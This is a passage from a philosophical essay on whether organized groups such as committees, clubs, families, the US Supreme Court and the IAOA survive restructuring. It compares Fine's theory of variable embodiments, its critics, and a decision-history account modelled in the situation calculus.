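Compatibility with a charter may also not be enough to make a later group the same as an earlier one. Suppose the foundation abolishes the prize committee in June, then sets up another in July under the same charter. The new committee has three different members and decides by unanimous vote, which the charter allows. Its structure is within the old committee's limits, but it might still be a second committee. Italy's graduation committees, after all, are different groups with the same grounds.

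Not everyone would agree that the July committee is new. Costigan (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups With a Look Toward Corporate Moral Responsibility*, imagines a university that disbands its basketball team in a budget crisis and starts recruiting again when money arrives. Costigan holds that the same team comes back into existence. The limits set by a group's charter and practices cannot settle whether this is right, because the university's rules might allow the same structure for a returning team as for a new one.

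Lasagni applies her test to a group that undergoes a change, so in each of her cases something already connects the earlier group to the later one. The connection might be causal origin, drawing on Ritchie's suggestion, or it might be the group's decisions, which would link its successive states. Either would add a condition to the flexibility margins, and the margins could still rule out some changes that the connection alone would allow.

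### Groups without a charter

Many groups never write down rules. In the interview for Elucidations, Ritchie describes a book club that begins with a few emails and develops roles that only later become conventional. The host, Matt Teichman, gives the example of a group of friends in which one person becomes the leader without an election, because the others have gradually developed a habit of deferring to him.

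A group of friends whose leader is the one they habitually defer to poses a special difficulty for the view that a group can restructure within limits set by its charter and practices. A committee's charter can stay the same while its voting rule changes, so the charter can be used to judge the change. Among the friends, the habit of deference both makes one of them the leader and constitutes his relation to the others. If they stop deferring to him, the group's structure changes along with the practice that was supposed to set the limits. Unless some other practice continues, such as always having lunch together, nothing determines whether the change was within those limits.

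Hanschmann's fictional bouldering club shows how another practice might help. At first the club has three members. Bear chooses the boulders, Ponyo decides how long they will spend on them, and Gattsu picks a restaurant for lunch. Gattsu later dies, and so many people join that the original jobs become obsolete. Bear becomes president and Ponyo the record keeper, and the members vote on who will hold new posts such as treasurer.

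Most people would agree with Hanschmann that it is still the same club. Lasagni can agree too, if the club's structure is grounded in a shared understanding that the members will climb together and divide the work as they see fit. If it is grounded instead in the founders' agreement about their three jobs, the club changed its grounds when it dropped those jobs. The members may never have had to decide which of these they had agreed to.

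Lasagni uses a definition to determine which changes a family survives. A nuclear family of two married parents and a daughter survives the birth of another child if and only if the definition of a nuclear family allows the number of children to vary. The problem of grain arises again here, because a family can satisfy several definitions at once. If the parents divorce, they and their children may no longer be a nuclear family in this sense, but they still fit Fine's broader description of a family. A defender of the view needs a reason to prefer one of these definitions.

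Lasagni also points out that partners may separate but remain legally married. The practices that structured their family have changed, but nobody has amended anything, so there is no procedure to compare with an anchor. She acknowledges that relationships are too fluid to fit easily into a code, and she does not say whether the family has survived.

A band often has both written and unwritten grounds. Suppose a band drops the drummer's position and uses recorded drums. If its contract does not require a drummer and the musicians agree to the change, the band survives according to these two grounds. But the fans may regard live drumming as essential. If their attitudes are also among the grounds, the band has ended, even though the same musicians still perform under the same contract. Whether the band survives therefore depends on how the identification problem is solved, and that problem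 is hardest to solve for groups like this one.

### What has the new structure

A more basic question is what a group must be if its structure can change. Hanschmann argues that a structuralist can accept neither of two readings of that claim. On the first, the structure itself gains or loses nodes, but structures are abstract and, like numbers and sets, do not change. On the second, the group replaces one structure with another, but if the group simply is the realization of the first structure, it cannot outlast that realization.

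Hanschmann directs this argument mainly at Ritchie's 2013 and 2015 papers. Lasagni could reply that the committee's structure is the broad pattern its charter sets, such as three members who decide by majority or by unanimity. That pattern stays the same when the committee switches voting rules, so neither reading creates a problem. This reply fits her description of both voting rules as consistent with the "kind of structure" that the charter sets.

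But on this answer the committee keeps its structure, and the theory becomes a version of the strict view in which the charter determines the level of detail. The answer also fails when the foundation amends the charter to allow a rule that the broad pattern excluded. To let the committee survive that amendment, Lasagni would have to deny that the committee is identical to the realization of any one structure, and explain what else it is.

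## The view that a group is one thing with different structures at different times

Fine has an account of what a group could be if it is not the realization of any one structure. He first worked it out in 1999 for material things, including the water in a river. The water may rise over a week, even though Monday's water may have reached the sea by Friday. So the thing that rises must be a single object, made up of different water on different days. Fine thinks groups are objects of this kind. The Supreme Court, for instance, would be one object, made up at different times of justices organized in different ways.

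Fine calls an object that can have different structures at different times a variable embodiment. Whatever makes up the object at a given time is its manifestation at that time, and the rule or function that determines the manifestation for each time is its principle.

### Wholes that can change and wholes that cannot

A group's manifestations are rigid embodiments, which are wholes with fixed parts in a fixed relation. A ham sandwich, for example, is more than a collection of ingredients because it does not exist until someone puts the ham between the slices of bread. The notation a, b, c/R stands for the whole that a, b and c form when they stand in the relation R. In January, the prize committee's manifestation was Ana, Ben, Carla/R.

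R can stand for the committee's whole network of relations, because one relation can combine several others. R holds of x, y and z when x convenes the other two, y is responsible to x for the minutes, and any two of the three can choose a winner. Fine builds the relation for a family in the same way, from the labels on its graph.

*Models for Hylomorphism* (Jacinto and Cotnoir 2019), a study of the theory's logic, sets out five postulates that matter for restructuring. In the table, F and G are principles, F(t) is what F selects at time t, and /F/ is the variable embodiment whose principle is F.

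| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | a, b, c, …/R exists at t ⟺ R holds of a, b, c, … at t | A rigid embodiment exists exactly when its parts stand in its relation |
| R3′ | a, b, c, …/R = a′, b′, c′, …/R′ ⟺ the state of a, b, c, … standing in R = the state of a′, b′, c′, … standing in R′ | Rigid embodiments are identical exactly when the states of their parts standing in those relations are identical |
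| V1 | /F/ exists at t ⟺ F(t) exists at t | A variable embodiment exists exactly when it has a manifestation |
| V3 | /F/ = /G/ ⟺ F = G | Variable embodiments are identical exactly when they have the same principle |
| V4 | F(t) is a part of /F/ at t | A manifestation is a temporary part of the variable embodiment |

R3′ relaxes the postulate R3, which says that wholes are identical only if they have the same parts and the same relation. Under R3, Ana and Ben would form one whole because she convenes him and a second whole because he answers her call. R3′ can count a single whole here if her convening him and his answering her call are the same state. As Jacinto and Cotnoir note, using R3′ therefore requires a separate account of when two states are the same.

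### The enlargement of 1863 in this notation

On March 2, 1863, the day before Congress added a tenth seat, nine justices stood in a relation R under which five votes made a majority of the full bench. Once a tenth justice took office, ten people stood in a new relation R′, under which a majority was six. If j₁ to j₁₀ are the justices, the principle F selects these manifestations:

- F(March 2, 1863) = j₁, …, j₉/R
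- F(January 1, 1864) = j₁, …, j₁₀/R′

The first whole stopped existing when R stopped holding among the nine (R1). The second is a different whole, since nine people standing in R is not the same state as ten people standing in R′ (R3′). A strict structuralist would conclude that there were two Courts. But if the Court is /F/, it existed on both dates, because F selected something on both (V1), and it was the same object, because the principle was the same (V3). Each rigid embodiment was only a part of the Court for a time (V4).

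Fine holds that a group's structure at a given time is the structure of its manifestation at that time, so a new structure requires a new manifestation but not a new group. This view also avoids Hanschmann's dilemma for structuralists. On this view, no abstract structure gained a node in 1863, and the Court could outlast the realization of its old structure because the Court was never identical to that realization.

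Vacancies are also less of a problem on this view. Between the act of March 3 and the arrival of the tenth justice, the Court had ten seats and nine members. F can select those nine people in a third relation, one that includes an open seat. The Court then continues to exist with an empty seat, which was hard to allow on Ritchie's account.

The theory can also explain how a group remains responsible for what it did under an earlier structure. A further postulate covers what Fine calls pro tem properties, which depend only on how a thing is at a given time. A variable embodiment shares these with its manifestation, so the Court had ten members in 1864 because its manifestation did. The Court also decided *Dred Scott* in 1857, but its ten-member manifestation did not, because that whole did not yet exist. The two can differ in this way because having decided the case in 1857 is not a pro tem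 property.

A restructuring may also change which person acts for the group. Fine supposes that for a company to declare bankruptcy is for its chief financial officer to declare it, and he attributes this role to the officer's position in the structure. If a reorganization gave that power to the chair of the board, the same company could still declare bankruptcy, but through the chair.

### Restructuring a part and restructuring the whole

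The parts of a manifestation may themselves be variable embodiments. Koslicki (2008) explains in *A Different Kind of Whole* that, on this theory, a car's engine and wheels are also variable embodiments because each can change its own parts. The same could be true of a company's departments. If the legal department replaces its head with a committee, the department has a new manifestation, but the company keeps its own because it still consists of the same departments in the same relation. The company has a new manifestation if it merges the legal department with accounting. The act of 1863 restructured the Supreme Court, but the federal judiciary, which includes the Court, could have kept the same manifestation if none of its other parts or relations had changed.

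In a handout on the theory, Moltmann suggests that a car is more plausibly a rigid embodiment whose parts are variable. A similar account of the Supreme Court would treat it as a fixed arrangement of nine offices, with different people manifesting each office in turn. This would explain how Barrett could succeed Ginsburg, but not how the Court gained a tenth seat, because a rigid embodiment cannot gain a part or change the relation among its parts. To allow for restructuring, a theory has to treat the group itself as variable, and not only its offices.

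### Limits that belong to a group's nature

A variable embodiment may be unable to take on some structures. Fine holds that any constraints on the structure of a group's manifestations are essential to the group. This follows from his view that a variable embodiment is essentially manifested in the way it is. A group that could break the constraints would have a different principle, so by V3 it would be a different group.

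Fine thinks the division into parents and children is essential to a family. The principle for the family of John, Mary and Sue can therefore select a manifestation with a second child or with only one parent, but not one in which the three are business partners who run a bakery. If they opened a bakery together, the partnership would be a second group with the same members.

Fine mentions no such division that a company must keep. A company's principle could select an organization with two departments in one year and one with forty in another, when most of its staff work in firms it has just bought. Any constraint essential to a company must be very loose, such as being a business of some kind. Fine says that a particular structure, or kind of structure, is essential to most groups but not to all.

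These essential limits differ from Lasagni's flexibility margins because they can never change. Suppose the prize committee's charter allows only majority voting and unanimity, and the foundation later amends it to allow choosing winners by lot. The committee cannot survive a switch to drawing lots if its principle selects only arrangements that the original charter allows, but it survives if the principle selects whatever arrangement the charter currently in force allows. Both principles fit everything that happened before the amendment, and the theory of embodiment gives no reason to prefer either one.

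### Many people instead of one whole

On Fine's theory, the group is a further object in the courtroom, in addition to the justices. Pagano (2023) observes that most philosophers, including Fine and Ritchie, take a group to be one thing, while a minority take it to be many things. Uzquiano (2018) belongs to the minority. *Groups* develops a theory of plural embodiment, on which a group at a given time is nothing over and above some people as they exemplify a complex condition. A queue, for example, is just some people as they exemplify a certain spatial arrangement.

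On this approach, the Court was nine people meeting a condition at the start of 1863 and ten people meeting a condition a year later. The approach does not require that the justices also composed some further thing. But nine people are not identical to ten people, so the conditions they met must be what makes this the history of one group.

If the condition was serving on the highest federal court, the nine justices met it before the enlargement and the ten met it afterward, so one group gained a member. If the condition also specified that the court had nine seats, nobody met it in 1864. Uzquiano's version can therefore describe the enlargement with fewer objects than Fine's, but its user still has to choose between these conditions.

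### Three principles for one Court

The main objection to Fine's theory is that it shows how a group could survive a restructuring but not when one has. Whether a group has survived depends on which principle or condition is chosen. The conclusion that the Court survived in 1863 depended on assuming that a single principle, F, selected both the nine-member and the ten-member whole. Other principles select the same nine justices as F on January 1, 1863, but not the same ten a year later.

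| Principle | Selected on January 1, 1863 | Selected on January 1, 1864 | Selected today |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: the Court, but only while it has nine seats | The nine justices in R | Nothing | The present justices |
| F: the highest federal court, whatever its size | The nine justices in R | The ten justices in R′ | The present justices |
| J: the Court until March 3, 1863, then the crew of a certain whaling ship | The nine justices in R | The ship's crew | Nothing, since the crew is long gone |

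If each principle defines an object, three objects had the same manifestation on January 1, 1863. /F/ survived the enlargement, and /J/ survived as a crew of whalers. /N/ went out of existence and came back in 1869, when Congress returned the Court to nine seats. Even a strict structuralist would reject that return, because the strict condition requires continuous realization, so a principle that matched the strict view would have to stop for good in 1863.

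Examining the Court on that January day could not have shown which of the three it was. All three had the same members, organization and powers, since a variable embodiment shares its pro tem properties with its manifestation. The three differed only in what would manifest them at other times.

### Which object the name picks out

The dispute about 1863 then becomes a question about which of these objects people call "the Supreme Court." The natural answer is /F/, since the Constitution fixes no size for the Court and everyone involved kept using the name for the enlarged bench. If that answer is right, the ordinary belief that the Court survived is true.

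But the reply relies on law and usage to identify the right object. Lasagni's theory uses much the same facts, so the theory of embodiment describes the Court's survival without adding any evidence for it. Usage may also be unclear. When a reading group incorporates as a publishing company, some members may use the old name for an object that continues through the change, while others use it for one that ended at incorporation.

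Whether money is owed can depend on which object a group's name refers to. The prize committee promised the winner a second installment when it still voted by majority, and it later adopted unanimity. One variable embodiment exists only while the committee votes by majority, and another exists under either rule. Both had the same manifestation on the day of the promise, so each seems to have an equal claim to have made it. The winner will insist that "the committee" names the object that still exists, while a foundation that wanted to keep its money could insist that it names the one that stopped existing when the rule changed.

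People can sometimes settle whether a group survives by making a decision about the group itself. Fine imagines a university department whose bylaws end every committee, such as a grievance committee, after a year unless a majority of the department consents to that particular committee continuing. The bylaws could likewise let a committee survive a new voting rule only if the department agreed that it should.

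The principle of such a committee refers to the committee itself, which looks circular. Fine compares it to defining a set as the set whose only member is itself. He suspects the circularity is harmless for committees, because the committee appears in its own definition only as something that department members think about. If he is right, a group's survival can depend partly on whether people decide that it survives. That gives a definite answer for the grievance committee, but few groups have such bylaws.

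### Too many objects

Another response to the three principles is to deny that they all define objects. The theory allows a variable embodiment for any "suitable" principle, but Koslicki points out that its only requirement for suitability is that the principle map times to things. She imagines an object that is manifested as a car at one moment and as a bunch of flowers on another continent at the next. /J/ is the same sort of object, manifested as a court at one time and a crew at another.

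Koslicki agrees with Fine that the arrangement of a thing's parts matters to what it is, but she takes the abundance of objects in his theory as a reason to look for a different one. If principles give the natures of objects, then every principle is the nature of something, and /J/ has a nature just as much as a court does. She also finds the connection between an object and its principle mysterious. A car's principle, for example, seems too abstract to be the car itself. Fine told her that he regards the principle as a part of the object, which commits him to rejecting the widely accepted rule that anything with a proper part must have another part separate from it.

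Jacinto and Cotnoir answer Koslicki's related complaint that the theory needs several unconnected notions of parthood. They show how to define Fine's notions in terms of a single one. This makes the theory simpler but does not remove any of the unwanted objects.

The theory must limit how many rigid embodiments there are, or it leads to a contradiction. Suppose that only three objects exist at some time. There are eight sets of these objects, counting the empty set. If every set corresponds to a property, and these properties yield rigid embodiments in the way the theory seems to allow, then at least eight objects must exist at that time, which contradicts the supposition. Starting with eight objects would require 256, and Cantor's theorem shows that the same problem arises even for infinite collections.

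Jacinto and Cotnoir avoid the contradiction by building objects in stages, so that each new whole uses only objects and relations from earlier stages. This restriction still allows objects like /J/. One of their proofs uses a variable embodiment whose manifestation is one simple object at the first of two times and an unrelated simple object at the second.

A different restriction comes from Fine's later work on postulation, which Koslicki discusses in an earlier article, *Towards a Neo-Aristotelian Mereology*. On this approach, what exists is relative to what people have postulated, and people postulate objects by interpreting "everything" to cover more than it did before. Koslicki replies that this may lead to relativism about what exists, which is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks that trees and people exist regardless of what anyone postulates.

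Her reply has less force for courts and committees, which plainly depend on what people set up. Congress established a Supreme Court, but nobody established an object that was a court until 1863 and a whaling crew after that. Still, postulation gives no reason to prefer /F/ to /N/, because a lawyer could introduce a name for the nine-seat Court as easily as historians name periods of the Court after its chief justices.

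### Why a principle must be more than a list

The theory also needs an account of what a principle is. Fine describes it as a function from times to things. Mathematicians usually treat a function as a set of pairs, and here each pair would consist of a time and a manifestation. Baratella (2023) argues in *Towards an Understanding of the Principle of Variable Embodiments* that a principle cannot be a function in this sense.

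Two of Baratella's objections concern partial functions, which give no output for some of their possible inputs. If the inputs include times when an object does not exist, an account of a man who died in 1900 might have to mention the year 2000. It would also make his existence depend on that year, although the world could have ended just after his death. A function restricted to the times when he exists avoids both problems. But Baratella's third objection still applies, because the restricted function is also a set, and nothing in our ordinary idea of a person suggests that sets belong to a person's nature.

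Baratella makes another point that matters more for restructuring: the same object could have had a different history, so its principle must be able to give different results in different circumstances. If the Court's principle were a list of times and manifestations, the list would pair January 1, 1864, with ten justices. Had Congress left the Court at nine seats, the list would have been different, and V3 implies that a different Court would have existed from 1789 on. The Court that first sat under George Washington therefore could not have existed without gaining a tenth seat in 1863. This is much harder to believe than anything the strict view implies about the enlargement.

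A more elaborate function could assign a separate list to each possible course of history. Baratella objects that this function would still be a set, and that it might include possible histories in which the object never exists. A supporter of the theory can reply that the function only represents the principle, but must then say what the principle is.

Baratella leaves open whether a principle might be a rule for getting from a time to a manifestation. If so, the Court could have had a different history, because "Select whatever court the Constitution makes supreme" is the same rule whether Congress provides nine seats or ten. But two differently worded rules might always select the same things, and V3 would have to specify whether they define one object or two. Jacinto and Cotnoir mention a version of the postulate on which such rules could define two objects.

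Treating principles as rules does not exclude /J/ either, since "the Court until March 3, 1863, then the crew" is also a rule. Nor does it exclude /N/. Baratella's arguments show that a principle has to allow for changes that might not have happened, but not which changes a particular group's principle allows.

In *Processes as variable embodiments*, Guarino and Guizzardi (2025) call the theory very powerful, though they acknowledge criticisms of its formal principles. They find it especially good at explaining how one process, such as the erosion of a cliff, can go on at different times. Physical causes link each state of the cliff to the next, which helps determine which states belong to the same erosion. A supporter who extends the theory to courts needs a comparable link between a bench of nine judges and a bench of ten.

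Baratella also requires an account of principles to explain how each one picks out a single object. His example is a world containing only two exactly similar spheres, whose principles must somehow differ. Graduation committees in Turin and Bari raise the same problem for groups. The rule "select the committee organized under the national bylaws" fits both committees, so it cannot be the principle of either. A suitable rule would have to refer to something that belongs to one committee alone, such as its founding or the later decisions that gave it its present form.

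## The view that a chain of permitted decisions carries a group through restructuring

In *Organisations and Variable Embodiments*, Roberta Ferrario, Claudio Masolo and Daniele Porello (2018) explain how an organization survives changes to its roles, rules and even goals by using its decisions to connect its earlier and later states. They accept Fine's view that an organization is one object with different manifestations, but they compare his principle for selecting those manifestations to a black box. The principle for a learned society differs from the one for the Italian Republic, and Fine doesn't say what the two have in common. They propose that both principles follow a decision history, the sequence of permitted decisions and actions that leads from an organization's founding to its present state.

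This answer is attractive partly because groups often restructure themselves on purpose. When the prize committee votes to require unanimity, the vote is an act of the committee, as was its promise to pay the winner. On the strict view, the committee could escape that promise by changing its voting rule. The decision-history view implies that the same committee made the promise and chose the new rule, so it still owes the money.

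### An association with a new officer

Their example is the International Association for Ontology and its Applications, or IAOA. Its founders formally established it in Trento, Italy, on April 29, 2009, according to IAOA's own wiki. It promotes research that connects philosophical ontology with fields such as linguistics, logic and computer science. Roberta Ferrario and colleagues describe it at three dates, as an illustration:

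- In 2010, its components include people such as Claudio, Leo and Peter, and roles such as president. They stand in a pattern of relations R.
- In 2012, Leo is no longer on the list and Amanda is, but the roles and R are the same.
- In 2016, the people are the same as in 2012, but there is a new role, membership officer, and a new pattern R′.

The 2016 change was a restructuring because it added the role of membership officer, who would register new members and pass their requests to the executive council for approval. In this version of Fine's theory, the components of a manifestation include roles as well as the people who play them, so a new role is a new component.

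On this view, the association could change much more than this. Its assembly could replace its purpose with research on defeasible logic, which studies conclusions that new information can overturn. It could even change the rule for amending its statute, which requires three-quarters of the members to attend and a simple majority of those present to vote in favor. Whatever changes, the manifestations of 2012 and 2016 belong to one association because permitted decisions lead from the first to the second.

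### Situations and actions

The paper makes this more precise using the situation calculus, a formal language for describing systems that change. A situation in this language is a history, not a state of affairs. The initial situation, s₀, is the history in which nobody has acted yet. If a is an action and s is a situation, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s.

A fluent is a statement that can be true in one situation and false in another. The model has only one kind, plays(p, r, s), which means that person p plays role r in situation s. Its only two kinds of action are enrolling a person in a role and unenrolling them from one. Precondition axioms specify when an action is possible (written Poss), and effect axioms specify what the action changes.

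Effect axioms alone imply that Paul is president once the association has enrolled him, but not that John, whom no action has affected, is still a member. The successor-state axiom does imply this, because it specifies everything that holds after an action, including whatever stays the same.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition of enrolling | Poss(enroll(p, r), s) ≡ ¬plays(p, r, s) | The organization can enroll p in r exactly when p does not already play r |
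| Precondition of unenrolling | Poss(unenroll(p, r), s) ≡ plays(p, r, s) | It can unenroll p from r exactly when p plays r |
| Effect of enrolling | plays(p, r, do(enroll(p, r), s)) | Afterward, p plays r |
| Effect of unenrolling | ¬plays(p, r, do(unenroll(p, r), s)) | Afterward, p does not play r |
| Successor state | plays(p, r, do(a, s)) ≡ (plays(p, r, s) ∧ a ≠ unenroll(p, r)) ∨ a = enroll(p, r) | After action a, p plays r exactly when p already played r and a did not unenroll p from it, or a enrolled p in r |

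The authors' example begins with John as both member and president. The organization first makes Paul president and then removes John from the presidency.

| Situation | Latest action | Who plays what | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | None | John is member and president | John, Member, President |
| s₁ | enroll(Paul, President) | John is member and president; Paul is president | John, Paul, Member, President |
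| s₂ | unenroll(John, President) | John is member; Paul is president | John, Paul, Member, President |

The successor-state axiom gives each entry in the third column. John is still a member at s₁ because he was one at s₀ and the action did not unenroll him. He is no longer president at s₂ because the latest action unenrolled him from that role.

A person who plays a role in a given situation is a component of the organization in that situation, and so is the role. (The paper's list for s₁ omits Paul, apparently by mistake.) Together, the components and the pattern of who plays which role match one of Fine's rigid embodiments, so each situation in the table corresponds to a manifestation. The manifestations at s₁ and s₂ have the same four components in different relations.

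Paul becomes president without becoming a member, since no axiom forbids it. A stricter association could add plays(p, Member, s) to the precondition for enrolling a president. Paul could not then become president at s₀, and the association would have to admit him as a member first. The model can represent an organization's rules this way, as limits on what the organization can do next.

### A tenth seat on the Supreme Court

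Roberta Ferrario and colleagues do not discuss courts, but the Supreme Court's expansion in 1863 can be modeled using only their definitions. The set of people and roles cannot vary in the situation calculus, so the model must contain ten seats from the start. At s₀, nine justices fill nine of the seats and the tenth is dormant, so the organization has eighteen components. The action enroll(j₁₀, Seat 10) then adds both the tenth justice and the tenth seat, bringing the total to twenty. If the justice in Seat 4 leaves, both the justice and the seat drop out, and the total returns to eighteen.

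The model correctly shows the Court gaining a node through a permitted step. But Congress created the tenth seat on March 3, before anyone filled it, and the model shows no change on that day. The model also represents a vacancy and an abolished seat in the same way, although a president can nominate someone only to a seat that still exists. A second fluent for whether a role exists, with actions for creating and abolishing roles, would solve both problems.

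A more serious omission is that the model cannot represent changes to the rules. Its preconditions apply in every situation, and the people and roles determine the list of possible actions. It therefore cannot describe a committee's move to unanimity or an amendment to a statute, though these are among the changes the authors most want to explain. They regard the model as a simplification that others can enrich.

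A richer model would need to represent how a group's decisions can change which decisions it can take later. For the prize committee, let a new fluent, needs(k, s), mean that a motion needs k votes in situation s, and let the action set(m) change that number to m. The precondition of set(m) is that at least k members vote for it. At first k is two. Ana and Ben vote for set(3) and Carla votes against, so the change passes. If Ana and Ben later regret it, they cannot return to two votes without Carla, because set(2) now needs three votes.

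*Relic* (2026), a formal model of organizations made up of several agents, includes rules of this kind. An update function revises the organizational state, which includes decision rights and adopted protocols, from one time to the next. But the governance process that makes these revisions has no time index, so the model seems to hold that process fixed. IAOA, by contrast, can amend its own rule for amendments.

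### When a permitted step is enough

On this view, two states can be successive states of one organization only if a permitted action leads from the first to the second. Suppose two different manifestations, e and e′, at successive times match the organization's state in situations s and s′, respectively. They can be successive manifestations of one organization only if there is an action a, possible in s, such that s′ = do(a, s).

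The words "only if" make this a necessary condition, so it can show that a group has not survived a change, but not that it has. For example, it excludes an object that was the Supreme Court until March 3, 1863, and a whaling crew afterward, because no permitted action turned the bench into the crew. But it does not exclude an object that was the Court only while the Court had nine seats, because that object had no manifestation right after the enlargement, and so there was no step to test. To conclude that the Court survived, one needs the converse, that whenever a permitted action leads from one state to another, both are states of the same organization.

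The converse is false as stated. The authors point out that different organizations may have the same components in the same pattern. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla also form a garden committee just like the prize committee, except that Ben is chair and Ana is secretary. If the prize committee may swap its officers, a permitted action leads from its state on Monday to a state exactly like the garden committee's on Tuesday. But if nobody swaps, the garden committee on Tuesday is not the prize committee. So the organization must actually have taken the action. The authors' fuller statement reflects this by making the organization's next state depend on the decisions and actions it takes.

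Even an organization's own decision may produce a different organization, and the real IAOA is a likely example. Loebe (2015), in *continuing revision of Swiss Statute and Bylaws, incl. recent versions*, described work on a Swiss statute to be put to a members' ballot. IAOA (2016) told its members in a newsletter that a "relocation of IAOA from Italy to Switzerland" was still on the agenda and would involve a formal foundation there. By late 2018 there was an IAOA in Bern with a statute dated June 23, 2016, according to IAOA's notice of its 2018 council election.

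But an Italian association still existed in 2019. That April, it and the Swiss association held their own assemblies and approved separate accounts. IAOA's notice of the Italian assembly (2019) lists 23 members and a quorum of half the members plus one at the first call, while IAOA's notice of the Swiss assembly (2019) lists 72 members and no quorum for ordinary motions. Roberta Ferrario sat on both associations' councils.

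If the association founded in Trento followed its own rules in setting up the Swiss one, a chain of permitted decisions runs from the 2009 founding to both bodies. They were two organizations, so at most one of them was the original. A sufficient condition would therefore have to separate decisions that change an organization from decisions that found another. The word "relocation" suggests a change, while "foundation" suggests a new body. A similar problem would arise in turning IAOA from a nonprofit into a company. According to the paper, this might require dissolving the old organization and founding a new one, and the answer seems to depend entirely on external rules.

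### Changes the group did not decide

The condition may also be too strict. When a justice dies, the Court's state changes without any action by the Court. Congress, not the Court, decided to add a tenth seat. The toy model avoids the second problem because it treats every action as the whole organization's, regardless of who made the decision.

A better solution would count any action by someone the rules empower, inside or outside the group, and any event to which the rules attach a consequence, such as a death that vacates a seat. The Court then survives both its enlargement and its vacancies. But the resulting history no longer consists only of the Court's own decisions, so it gives less support to the paper's view that an organization's own agency drives its development.

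Minor breaches of the rules are another difficulty. In 2018, IAOA's vote on its accounts ran into a hardware failure, a missed quorum and trouble with the voting system. The last ballot closed on May 15, but IAOA's notice of that assembly (2018) gives April 30 as the legal deadline for announcing the result. It would be absurd to conclude that the late vote ended the association. A defender of the view needs to say which breaches matter, and revolutions make this more pressing.

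This view is meant mainly for formal organizations. A circle of friends who gradually come to defer to one person may never decide anything about their structure, in which case no decision would connect the circle before the change to the circle after it.

### Two histories with the same states

Because they emphasize decisions, the authors reject Fine's postulate V3, that variable embodiments are identical exactly when their principles are. They read a principle as only selecting a manifestation for each time, so two organizations that always had the same manifestations would have the same principle, and V3 would imply that they are one organization. The authors object that different actions can produce the same change of state.

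For example, a member may leave IAOA because she resigns or because the association expels her. The list of members and roles could be the same afterward either way. But an association that expelled her without good reason may owe her an apology, whereas one that merely accepted her resignation does not. An account based only on the lists from before and after she left omits this difference.

Their toy model is too simple to provide such a case. Each action changes exactly one fact about who plays which role, so two successive charts are enough to identify the action between them. In the example of John and Paul, the association could instead have removed John first and then made Paul president. The final chart would be the same, but the intermediate state would have no president instead of two, so the manifestations would still differ. The objection to V3 needs a richer model in which resignation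 and expulsion are separate actions with the same effect on the chart.

The paper suggests two repairs. The first adds the decisions taken at a given time to the components of the manifestation at that time. Resignation and expulsion then give different manifestations, and V3 can stay. The second keeps V3 by treating a principle, as Baratella does, as more than a list of times and manifestations. A principle such as "select whatever results from the decisions taken since the founding in Trento" already refers to the history of decisions.

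Their other repair reduces an organization to a pair, ⟨e₀, [a₁, …, aₙ]⟩, where e₀ is its manifestation at its founding and [a₁, …, aₙ] is the complete sequence of its actions. Taken literally, this means that if the association's sequence includes creating a membership officer, the same association could not have decided against the new role. Yet they reject V3 partly because organizations freely choose among the actions open to them.

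A better version of the view would identify an organization by its founding and use the later decisions to trace what became of it. IAOA could then have rejected the membership officer and still been IAOA, because its founding would have been the same. This version also distinguishes the graduation committees in Turin and Bari, which were founded separately. If the foundation abolishes the prize committee in June and sets up a similar one in July, the July committee is new, unless the foundation had the power to revive the old one and used it.

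Some management scholars also connect an organization's identity to its history, but they ask when members or outsiders recognize it as the same organization. Roberta Ferrario and colleagues separate that question from their own, which is whether it is the same. If a fire destroyed the prize committee's minutes and everyone forgot the promise to the winner, it would still be the committee that made the promise.

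### Total transformation

On this view, "in an organisation, everything can change," as long as each change rests on powers the organization has at the time. This explains how Fine's Inconstants could be one society with a new structure every year. If each year's government has the power to install the next, the changes form a single history, no matter how little the governments resemble one another.

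By the same reasoning, a group can survive a complete transformation. Suppose IAOA's assembly narrows its purpose to defeasible logic, then begins running summer schools, then opens a campsite for the students, and finally stops teaching. It replaces its officers and rules along the way, always by the required vote. On this view, the resulting campsite business is still the association that philosophers and computer scientists founded in Trento.

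Anyone who denies that the campsite business is the original association has to say which step produced a new organization, and no single step looks large enough. But the criterion does not require the steps to be small. If the statute lets the assembly rewrite everything at once, the association could become a campsite business in a single meeting, and the criterion would still count it as the same association. Someone who accepts the slow transformation only because it is slow therefore has a reason to look for a further condition.

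The decision-history view could include a limit based on kinds, such as that a learned society can never become a business, because it leaves open whether types are rigid. But it does not require such a limit, and the law sometimes allows an organization to change its type and continue. The view therefore works best if one already believes that an organization remains the same because of its agency over time, and not because its later form resembles its earlier one.

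### Whether the criterion is circular

A critic may object that the criterion is circular. A decision connects two states of an organization only if the organization had the power to make it. The prize committee's vote on unanimity counts only if the voters were acting as that committee, so we apparently have to identify the committee before we can apply the test.

The test is less circular than it looks. To check the vote, one has to know which committee was meeting that day and what its rules allowed, but one does not have to assume that the committee with the new rule is the same one. The test can start with the founding, use the powers that existed then to check the first decision, and proceed one decision at a time. It works even if a rule gives a committee more power after five years, because the earlier steps will already have established whether the committee is five years old.

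Self-reference is harder to avoid when the decision is about whether the same group continues. In Fine's example, a university department votes to let a grievance committee outlast its first year. The reference is direct because the department must consent to that very committee continuing. Fine also finds an indirect reference in the committee's formation, since the bylaws require the department's consent before anyone can set it up. In that case the department consents to there being some committee of a certain sort, and the new committee must be one that this consent covers.

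Just as the direct reference resembles the set defined as its own only member, the indirect one resembles the definition of the natural numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. This second definition is impredicative, meaning that it refers to a collection of sets that includes the one it defines. Mathematicians who think that sets exist independently of definitions can accept both definitions, since each may pick out a set that already exists. Both look illegitimate to those who think that people construct sets, because the set is not available until the construction is complete.

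Fine replies that the committee enters its own definition only through the department's thoughts. He is answering the worry that his account might appear to fail because committees seem to be things people construct. In his image, the committee is "behind a mental barrier" and has only a partial existence in people's minds, which may be enough for the definition to work. It is also hard to remove the reference to the committee by describing the consent in other terms. If the department agrees that three colleagues should meet regularly and hear complaints, it may have approved only an informal group.

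Fine's explanation is most useful for the vote that creates the committee, since people can think about and approve something that does not yet exist. Defenders of the decision-history view have a simpler reply about the vote at the end of the year. The committee already exists by then, and its founding and first year identify it. The members can therefore easily refer to it, and their decision concerns only its future.

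A department's consent cannot guarantee that the same committee continues. The department might follow its bylaws exactly and vote to set up two new committees, declaring each to be the old one, but the vote could not make both of them identical to the old committee.

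## The view that the answer depends on context, and the test of splits and mergers

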